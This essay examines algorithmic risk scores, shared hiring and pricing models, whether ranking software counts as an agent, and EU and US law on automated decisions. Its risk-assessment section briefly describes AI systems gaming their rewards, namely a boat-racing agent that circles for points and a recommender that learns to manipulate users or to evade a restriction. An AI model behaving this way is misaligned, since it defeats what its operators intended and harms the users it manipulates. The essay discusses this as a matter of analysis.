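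People can reject most of a score's recommendations and still be influenced by it, as judges in Virginia were. When a nonviolent offender scored below a cut-off, the judge received a recommendation to keep them out of prison or jail. Judges still incarcerated more than half of the offenders who got this recommendation. But Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

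Judges departed from the scores most consistently for young defendants. Age is a strong predictor of reoffending, so young people tend to have high risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. In the version of the study published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Whether the judges' discretion did more good than harm depends partly on how one weighs those two effects.

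These courts don't seem unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on risk scores in criminal justice, mostly from the United States, and concluded that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them. The scores are also only moderately accurate. In one review of six bail tools, a person who reoffended or missed court had a higher score than one who did neither about 64 to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

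The research is good evidence that judges don't simply do what a score recommends. It is weaker evidence about hiring or welfare offices, because a judge hears each case individually, often with a defence lawyer present. A recruiter who never opens the bottom thousand applications has no chance to disagree with their scores, so the records will contain no overrides of those scores.

### A health score that predicted cost

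Checking a score against the facts of a case helps only if the score measures the right thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial score that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra help with complex health problems. The score, typical of software that affected millions of patients, predicted the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was.

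Sicker patients often cost more to treat, but having less access to care can lower a patient's costs without making them less ill. Suppose one of two equally ill patients will receive $10,000 of care next year, while the other, who has trouble getting appointments, will receive $7,000. A programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 admits only the first, even if both predictions are exactly right.

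American health systems spend less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors who saw one patient at a time would have struggled to notice the pattern, and comparing the scores with patients' later bills would have shown nothing wrong. Researchers found it by comparing the health of many patients with the same score. Like the weights in a feed, the choice to predict cost was a human decision made once and applied to everyone. Doctors could have corrected some individual cases, but changing what the score predicted would correct the problem for all patients.

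### Ten employers and one score

When many institutions buy the same score, an error that lowers a person's score will probably hurt them at all of those institutions. This is an example of algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model or on models that make the same errors.

Suppose a million people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer rejects 30% of them. If the employers decide independently, all ten will reject about 6 people on average (0.3¹⁰ of a million). If they all use the same score and cut-off, they will all reject the same 300,000 people.

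| How the ten employers decide | Rejected by each | Rejected by all ten, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with equally strong applicants | 30% | 6 |
| Independently, with half the applicants weaker | 30% | About 490 |
| With one shared score and cut-off | 30% | 300,000 |

In the middle row, half the applicants have a 10% chance of rejection at each employer and the other half have a 50% chance. If some applicants are weaker than others, employers will often reject the same people even without sharing any software. A higher rate of repeated rejection than chance would predict therefore does not by itself show that a shared algorithm is the cause. An auditor who looked at only one employer would see the same 30% rejection rate in every row.

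Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, object that such examples confuse passing a screening test with getting a job. If the ten employers have 500,000 jobs between them and fill them all, 500,000 applicants will miss out whether or not the employers share a score. Employers with a shared ranking would move down the list as others hired the people at the top. Examples with a fixed cut-off make separate scores look better by assuming, in effect, that using separate scores creates more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to find and correct.

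This is a strong objection to the claim that monoculture causes mass unemployment, but a weaker answer to concerns about who misses out and for how long. Suppose a tenth of applicants fail to find a job each year. If everyone's chances are drawn afresh each year, only one person in 1,000 fails three years running, but someone at the bottom of an unchanging shared ranking fails every time. The objection also applies less well to loans than to jobs, because the number of loans isn't fixed.

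### When a better algorithm leads to worse hiring

Employers can lose from monoculture as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that hire in random order, each choosing one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own judgement or an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

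In an invented example of what can go wrong, only one of three job candidates is any good. A firm's own judgement ranks this person first 60% of the time, second 25% and last 15%. The algorithm ranks them first 65% of the time, second 22% and last 13%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own judgement | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | 44.5% | 42.7% |
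| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.7% | 43.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 43.5% chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44.5% if neither had adopted it. When the firms share the algorithm's ranking, the good candidate goes unhired whenever the algorithm ranks them last, which happens 13% of the time. With separate rankings, the second firm often notices someone the first has overlooked, so the good candidate goes unhired only 11% of the time.

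Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions. For any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if neither used it. Some shared algorithms still improve hiring. In the example, both firms would do better sharing an algorithm that ranked the good candidate last only 5% of the time.

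The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies how far total welfare can fall in a hiring market where firms receive advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many different algorithms into one, which could preserve the benefit of varied opinions, but they are unsure whether this is practical.

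### Do different systems fail the same people?

Institutions that buy from different companies may still get similar scores. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined how three commercial systems classified each of eleven datasets of faces, speech and written reviews. In every dataset, all three systems failed on the same items more often than they would have if their errors were independent. For one set of spoken commands, the systems had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If those errors were independent, about 2.7% of the recordings would be misclassified by all three systems, but 12.9% were.

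Improving one system did little to correct the items that every system got wrong. These items made up 27% of the errors that an improving system could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. When Amazon's software for judging the tone of reviews improved on one dataset, it corrected 303 reviews that it had previously misclassified. None of these were reviews that both rivals had also misclassified.

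Different models can be expected to succeed and fail on some of the same items, because some items are harder than others. People also share mistakes with each other, and on a set of images of skin conditions, dermatologists' successes and failures overlapped more than the models' did. But only the models' results overlapped more on images of darker skin than on images of lighter skin.

The pymetrics data come from real applicants. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the software, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected the average share of applicants, 41.8%, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for this and still found significantly more repeated rejection than expected by chance.

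Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so different models judged the same performance. This was probably a more common cause than employers using exactly the same model, which would be the most direct one. Although 42 models served more than one company, very few people applied to two employers with the same model.

To see whether this pattern was peculiar to algorithms, Bommasani and colleagues examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, repeated rejection was no more common than chance would predict. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimenters had designed the applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in strength, and those differences alone produce repeated rejections, as the middle row of the ten-employer table shows. Without an independent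 measure of the applicants' abilities, it isn't possible to say how much of the excess came from using one vendor.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52. But when they simulated applications only to positions connected to an applicant's real ones through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

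An average across many employers can also hide problems. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 that American regulators use as a rough threshold for investigating discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately and found that about 10.6% fell below the threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

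### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers increasingly use large language models to screen applications, and these models are more alike than the number of companies selling them might suggest. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People would probably also agree more than 33% of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

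Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each used a language model to rank real résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If every firm had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have received no interview. Choosing a model at random for each firm reduced the figure to about 20%, still far above the 0.3% that completely independent rankings would have produced.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and the results were more favourable to monoculture. Applicants who found jobs liked them more when all firms used the same model, because the few it ranked highly had several offers to choose from. Firms did worst with a single shared model chosen at random and best with the newest models, which made similar errors but were more accurate. Applying to more firms helped applicants less under monoculture. Applying to 30 firms instead of one roughly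 doubled an applicant's chance of a job when the firms shared a model, but multiplied it by about seven when their rankings were random.

Part of the similarity seems to come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when its developer trains it to follow instructions and give useful answers. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models before and after post-training by asking them to choose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other person. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%.

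Most of this increase arose because the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications, and so agreed more about who was the better candidate, rather than because of prejudice. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones with otherwise identical profiles. An employer that tested only its own model might find a small age bias without knowing that most other employers' models had it too.

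These were fairly small open models, and they were given short profiles instead of full résumés. The studies show that separate models can reject the same people, but neither followed real job seekers, so they don't show how often this keeps anyone out of work.

### RealPage and rents

Shared software can also affect prices. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords, who then decide what to charge. The US government and several states sued RealPage, alleging that it collected nonpublic information from competing landlords and used that information to align their rents (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026).

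Suppose two neighbouring buildings both charge $2,000 a month. If one raises its rent to $2,100, some of its tenants may move next door, and this risk helps keep rents down. If the same software recommends $2,100 to both landlords and both accept, neither loses tenants to the other. The landlords don't have to speak to each other, and each decides separately to approve the rent.

RealPage and its critics disagree about how often landlords accept the software's recommendations. In a 2022 ProPublica investigation, former RealPage employees said that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the suggestions, and legal experts raised concerns that the software could produce cartel-like behaviour. RealPage has replied that landlords are free to reject its recommendations, that they accept them much less often than critics allege, and that the software also recommends lower rents when demand is weak.

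The acceptance rate wouldn't show how much the recommendations affect rents, for the same reasons as with judges. A landlord who would have charged $1,900 might see a recommendation of $2,000 and settle on $1,980. That counts as a rejection, even though the recommendation raised the rent by $80. Another landlord might accept a recommendation of $2,000 having already planned to charge that amount.

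Estimating the effect on rents requires working out what landlords would have charged without the software. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that anticompetitive pricing cost tenants in buildings that used pricing algorithms an average of $70 a month. This estimate is much less certain than an experimental result, because nobody has randomly assigned landlords to use the software. Landlords who adopt it may differ from those who don't, and some rent increases may come from better forecasts of demand rather than weaker competition.

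RealPage agreed to settle with the federal government in November 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) says the agreement stops the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data to calculate recommendations and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). ProPublica reports that the company must also end its market surveys, remove or redesign features that limit rent decreases or align competitors' prices, accept a court-appointed monitor and help prosecutors in their case against landlords.

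A group that favours stronger enforcement criticised the RealPage deal, but the government told the court that it fully resolved the problem (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal in May 2026. The case against the landlords continued separately. The judge had approved a settlement with Greystar in March (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*), and the government proposed one with another landlord, Willow Bridge, in July.

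These terms restrict some of the software's features and the data that RealPage can use, but they don't limit how many landlords in a city can use the software. If the main problem was the exchange of private information, the settlement should fix much of it. If rents also rose because competing landlords followed recommendations from the same model, some of the effect could remain even when the model uses only public data.

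## Whether these systems are agents

Suppose rents rise across a city after most landlords start using the same pricing model. One could say that the software raised the rents, that the company behind it did, or that the landlords did, using a tool with no aims of its own. The description people choose affects whom they hold responsible and what they try to regulate.

Agency is the capacity to act on the world in pursuit of goals, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) surveys the main positions. On the traditional view, an agent has beliefs and desires that cause its actions. Functionalists look at what a system can do and how it is organised, so they can speak of degrees of agency. Enactivists have the strictest standard, because they require something like a living system, which maintains its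 own boundaries and has its own conditions for survival. A feed ranker clearly fails that standard, so the remaining dispute is mostly about functionalist accounts.

### Software with some agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't try to say where agency begins. They list four characteristics that give a system more of it, especially in combination:

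- **Underspecification:** how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world without a person stepping in.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

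Autonomy corresponds mainly to directness of impact, so the autonomy scales cover roughly one of the four characteristics of agency. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues call these robots autonomous but not agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also treat autonomy as one dimension of agency, alongside efficacy, the complexity of a system's goals and the range of tasks it can perform.

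*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right will start going left if someone moves the cheese and the mouse has a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

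Thermostats are a borderline case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, so by this test it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent.

Like a thermostat, a credit classifier that nobody updates keeps applying the same rule, whatever effects its outputs have. Suppose a lender starts charging higher interest to people with low scores, and the higher payments push more of them into default. The classifier will go on scoring people the same way until its developers replace it.

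It is harder to say whether a regularly retrained ranker is an agent. In the earlier example of the video site, retraining settled on a prediction of 0.6, but it would settle on 0.3 if predictions stopped affecting how prominently the site displayed the video. The process therefore adapts to a change in its effects. But it doesn't seem to adapt in order to increase viewing, since a prediction of 1 would have brought more viewing and retraining never produced it.

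Kenton and colleagues' full procedure also checks whether a system stops adapting once its outputs no longer affect the result it supposedly pursues. Retraining would keep adapting to changes in how much people watched even if the predictions had no influence on viewing. It would stop only if the predictions no longer affected the training error. The retraining process therefore seems to pursue accuracy, and the operator's ranking formula then uses the accurate predictions to get engagement.

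A recommender trained for long-term reward comes closest to being an agent. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, posts from the opposing side made users click more later, and training would have produced a different strategy if they hadn't. Kasirzadeh and Evans define exploiting "user tampering" using almost the same comparison as Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, but their definition covers only effects on users' preferences.

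Chan and colleagues don't grade these three systems, so the first four rows of this table are rough judgements.

| | Classifier that never changes | Ranker retrained on clicks | Recommender trained for long-term reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low | Moderate | High |
| Directness of impact | Low with a loan officer, high with automatic refusal | High for the order of posts, low for what people read | Same as the ranker |
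| Goal-directedness | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Long-term planning | Little or none | Little or none | High |
| Adapts to changed effects while in use | No | Only when retrained | Generally not after training ends |
| Adapts if one includes how it was made | Yes, through its developers | Yes, to stay accurate | Yes, to increase long-term reward |

The last column includes the word "generally" because a recommender that has finished training can still respond to a user's latest clicks, so it may adapt to some changes during a session. Kenton and colleagues usually conclude that the training process is an agent and the finished system isn't.

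Their test also casts doubt on one proposed safeguard, which rewards a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. If developers build that model from past clicks, it will partly reflect how people react to recommendations. The recommender could still adapt to its influence on users, even though its reward no longer depends directly on their new opinions.

The best reason to call some of this software partly agentic is that its developers choose a reward without knowing how the trained system will obtain it. Chan and colleagues object to the common view that designers fully control how their systems behave. They warn that people who deny that software can have agency may not notice when they give up their own.

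### The operator and its software

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on which variables an investigator includes. If a diagram of a system leaves out a real decision, whatever that decision directly affects may look like a decision instead. So if a diagram of a feed leaves out the employees who chose the weights, the software can appear to be the only decision-maker.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) builds on earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit to argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. An agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on those goals in line with its beliefs.

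Facebook seems to have met all three conditions in 2018, when it saw engagement falling and changed News Feed's ranking to increase engagement. A company that changes its ranking in response to results also passes Kenton and colleagues' test. Their first example of an agent is a firm that would change its prices if customers responded to them differently.

List argues that social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, and that this is a provisional reason to think they literally are agents. Fourie describes an objection by the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez, who holds that only individual people have real intentions and that corporations merely carry them out. This dispute makes little practical difference to a ranking system like News Feed, because either Facebook or its managers decided how much a comment was worth, not the software.

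On X, the company sets the ranking objective and can change it. Users can mute accounts or switch to the chronological feed, but they can't change the weight of a reply. Control over the health score was more divided. Its developer chose to predict cost, while health systems decided whether to buy the score and which patients to help. A health system could stop using the score, but an individual doctor could only make exceptions.

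A group can cause something without being an agent. List excludes unorganised collections such as the pedestrians on a street, and doesn't think striking workers necessarily form a group agent either. RealPage and each large landlord would probably qualify as individual agents, but the landlords who use RealPage's software probably wouldn't qualify as a group agent, even if their decisions together raised rents.

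An operator and its recommender could also both be agents, just as a company and its employees can be. List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) describes organised groups and AI systems as two examples of a similar phenomenon. But List suggests that weaker AI systems may be just "advanced tools". That seems right for a fixed classifier, and probably for a ranker that adds up predictions using weights that employees have chosen.

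### Influence without agency

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agents in terms of seven capacities: representing the environment, pursuing goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning and doing all this without outside control. In their view, even a sponge larva that swims towards light has some agency, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. But they note that people don't typically consider systems that recognise digits, label images or predict protein structures to be agents, because these systems only predict and categorise.

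The description "without making autonomous decisions" fits a credit score well but a feed ranker less well, because the ranker also selects posts by their expected value and puts them on the screen, which resembles decision-making. The ranker's goals still come from outside the system, but Chai and Railton say the same of most current AI agents, so that alone doesn't rule out calling it an agent.

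A more general argument for this position is that influence doesn't require goals. Suppose a website lists plumbers in alphabetical order. If position affects clicks there as it does on Google, the first plumber will get more business than the tenth, even though the list has no goal. Hardt and colleagues' definition of performative power doesn't mention the software's goals.

The system with the least agency can have the largest total effect. In the example of the ten employers, all ten rejected the same 300,000 people because they used one fixed score with the same cut-off. If ten sophisticated AI recruiters made independent decisions instead, hiring would involve more agency, but far fewer people would be rejected by every employer.

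Dai (2024) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that in ethical matters AI is better understood as the outcome of political competition between people with conflicting aims than as an agent. This view fits Facebook's News Feed, because publishers, political parties, researchers and executives wanted different things from it, and its weights reflected whose wishes had prevailed.

### Harm to individuals and harm through social structure

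Influence can be objectionable even when no one person has a strong complaint. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) distinguish interactional from structural criticisms of it. An interactional criticism asks whether one party to an interaction has wronged another, as when a website tricks a user into giving up private data. A structural criticism looks at the social arrangements that such interactions create, including who gains power, knowledge and resources, and what many small effects add up to.

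In the example of 10 million choices, few people could say that the operator had seriously wronged them by shifting their chance of choosing A by half a percentage point. But the operator gained the ability to change 50,000 choices, and the public had no say in whether it should have that ability.

Benn and Lazar call this kind of influence "stochastic manipulation" when it exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions, including their failure to coordinate. They argue that it wrongs each individual less than manipulation that is likely to succeed, partly because it disrespects them less. The main problem is that a few people can influence a whole population.

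They also argue that individual consent can't justify this power. A company might need data from only a fifth of the population to train a model that makes sensitive predictions about everyone else. Someone who refuses to share more than the minimum therefore gains little privacy, and most people can't reasonably give up the internet.

Benn and Lazar conclude that the central problem is legitimacy, meaning whether the people who hold this power have a right to it. Better rankings wouldn't solve this. A platform that promoted reliable news might improve public debate, but its staff would be deciding which news was reliable. Benn and Lazar think giving governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse, and they don't claim to have a solution.

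In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White (2024) rejects the idea that this influence controls people. White cites evidence that most targeted advertisements don't work and research showing that people's goals, motives and past experiences affect what they notice. On this view, platforms do harm by shaping what people value, not by seizing their attention against their will.

This is a good answer to claims that users are helpless, but a weaker objection to Benn and Lazar's argument. They agree that targeted advertising is unlikely to persuade any particular person. However, small effects add up only if they exist and point in the same direction, and several large experiments on feeds detected no change in opinion. Benn and Lazar's confidence that automated influence played a significant role in recent political upheavals goes beyond this evidence. Their argument about legitimacy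 requires only the weaker claim that a few companies can change what millions of people see, though its urgency depends on how much difference those changes make.

### Whether a risk assessment needs the word

A risk assessment can cover most of these systems' influence without mentioning agency. An assessor can ask how many people a system reaches, how much it could change their behaviour, who can change its objective and whether the people affected can avoid it. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health score without having to decide whether the score was an agent.

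Agency matters more when an assessor has to predict what will happen after a safeguard is in place. A fixed classifier will keep making the same kinds of errors, but a system trained for reward can learn a way around a restriction. Chan and colleagues describe a system trained on a boat-racing game that drove in circles because this scored more points than finishing the course. If an operator stopped a long-term recommender from showing polarising posts, it might learn another way to make users easier to please with further training. Even without an agreed definition of an agent, an assessor can usefully ask, and should ask, whether the system would behave differently if its effects on people changed, and whether its training rewards such effects.

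Agency would be a poor threshold for deciding which systems to examine. Chan and colleagues suggest that societies could ban AI above a certain level of agency from sectors such as finance, health care and criminal justice. Such a ban might keep out a system that made long-term plans, but it would not cover a simple score used on millions of patients. Chan and colleagues themselves note that individually minor decisions can together do lasting damage, and give the example of a rent-setting algorithm.

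### Keeping the operator responsible

Dai quotes three conditions from List and Pettit that an agent must also meet to be morally responsible: it must face a choice between right and wrong, be able to judge the options, and have control over which it takes. A feed ranker can't judge whether a post is good for public debate. A language model that labels posts might be able to, but it would still have no control over how the company uses its labels.

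If responsibility moved to the software, the people able to fix a problem would have less reason to do so. Software has no money to compensate anyone, and a ranker can't decide to pursue a different objective. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) similarly argues against giving AI systems legal personality because developers could build autonomy into a system and then deny controlling it, much as some shareholders have misused limited liability.

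Chan and colleagues avoid this problem by separating agency from responsibility. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, even though the employee is an agent. An operator can likewise be responsible for a recommender that learned a strategy the operator did not specify.

However, it can be difficult to blame particular people. For instance, neither the developers of the health score nor the doctors who used it may have noticed its bias. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that an organisation can bear responsibility that isn't reducible to that of its members, so the organisation could still be responsible in such cases.

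List wants regulators to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the software can act as a moral agent or liability is transferred to someone else. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral agency is too demanding. It adds that transferring liability can plausibly fill a gap in responsibility only when there is an independent reason to hold the group that receives it responsible. Such a reason exists for most ranking systems, because the operator chose the objective and can change it.

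Operators can't foresee every effect of their systems. The Chinese video company presumably didn't expect its bedtime reminders to increase late-night viewing. But unlike its users, it had the data to discover the effect and the ability to change the recommender.

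## Laws that depend on who made the decision, and laws that depend on reach

Laws on automated decisions usually apply when software decides, or nearly decides, something about a particular person. The EU's Digital Services Act instead places its heaviest duties on platforms with many users, regardless of whether a person or software makes each decision. Credit and hiring scores mostly fall under laws on automated decisions, while social media feeds mostly fall under the Digital Services Act.

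### Decisions without a human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person put their own case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

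Article 22 rarely applies to feeds, because the order of posts on one evening hardly ever affects a reader as much as being refused a loan. The article also has no provision for adding up small effects on many readers.

The word "solely" also seems to exclude many credit scores. If a credit agency calculates the score and a bank employee signs the refusal, neither the agency nor the bank appears to have made a solely automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed part of this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

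### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint, and she went to a court in Wiesbaden. The court asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be a decision under Article 22.

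The CJEU considered the article's three conditions in turn:

- **There must be a decision.** The GDPR doesn't define the word, but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The court read this broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically from personal data.
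- **It must have a legal or similarly significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when someone applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases. Lenders therefore drew "strongly" on the score, and it affected applicants significantly.

The score was therefore a decision in its own right, and SCHUFA had made it. A bank employee who takes a real part in the refusal can stop the refusal from being solely automated, but the score is automated whatever the employee does. Once the score counts as the decision, the employee's behaviour matters only as evidence of how heavily the bank relies on the score.

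The court also argued that if the bank alone made a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. The bank might have to explain it, but generally wouldn't have the information. OQ could then have been left without an explanation from either company.

Scoring of this kind is now unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The law firm Bristows notes in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* that the judgment extends Article 22 to companies that only supply a score to someone else. In a February 2025 ruling involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

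The SCHUFA judgment still leaves much uncovered. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The CJEU did not say how much reliance counts as strong. Suppose loan officers weigh a score against the rest of each file, and the score raises the refusal rate from 20% to 30% among a million applicants. The score causes 100,000 extra refusals, but the officers may not rely on it strongly enough for Article 22 to apply to any of those refusals.

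The finding about "almost all cases" also shows that scores matched outcomes, but it doesn't prove that the scores caused the refusals. Lenders might have refused many of the same people for other reasons. In the Dane County bail experiment, when the judge did not see the recommendation, his decision still matched it in about 70% of cases.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers software that makes no decisions. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, including predictions and recommendations. Feed rankers and credit-scoring systems based on machine learning fit this definition.

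Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself. The Act's requirements for risk management, record-keeping and human oversight apply mainly to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. The list includes software that filters job applications and software that assesses people's creditworthiness.

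In 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft says that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's intended purpose or area of use. A credit score that a loan officer reads is then in the same category as one that triggers an automatic refusal.

Article 6(3) makes the system's role in the decision relevant again. It exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must do at least one of four things:

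- carry out a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

Software that sorts incoming documents by type might qualify, for example.

But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The GDPR defines profiling as using personal data automatically to evaluate things such as someone's economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Personal credit scores and rankings of job applicants by predicted performance both do this. A lender therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by showing that its officers often override the score. This is sensible, since the risk scores in Virginia affected sentences even though judges often overrode them.

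These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The rules for Annex III systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The Commission is due to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

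No entry in Annex III specifically covers social media feeds. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms to the list, but the final law left them out. The closest entry covers AI that is "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour. The European Partnership for Democracy (2026), which had asked the Commission to clarify this entry, welcomed the draft guidelines and said they included far more than people had expected.

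The word "intended" still limits what the entry can cover. X's ranked feed changed some users' opinions about current events in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, but a feed designed to maximise engagement isn't necessarily intended to influence votes. A tool designed to send voters persuasive messages could fall under the entry even if it persuaded nobody.

The Act also bans some manipulative techniques, and the ban can apply even when nobody intended the effect. But the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. That would be hard to prove for a feed that moved each reader's chance of choosing an option by half a percentage point.

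### Colorado and California

American states differ widely on how much software must contribute to a decision before their laws apply. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, applied when a system was a "substantial factor" in a decision about something important, such as a job or a loan. To meet that test, the system only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering it, according to an analysis published by Mondaq.

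That law never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 while a legal challenge was pending (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

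The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software "materially influences" a decision in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a minor factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. The law excludes search, advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, so it is unlikely to cover ordinary social media feeds.

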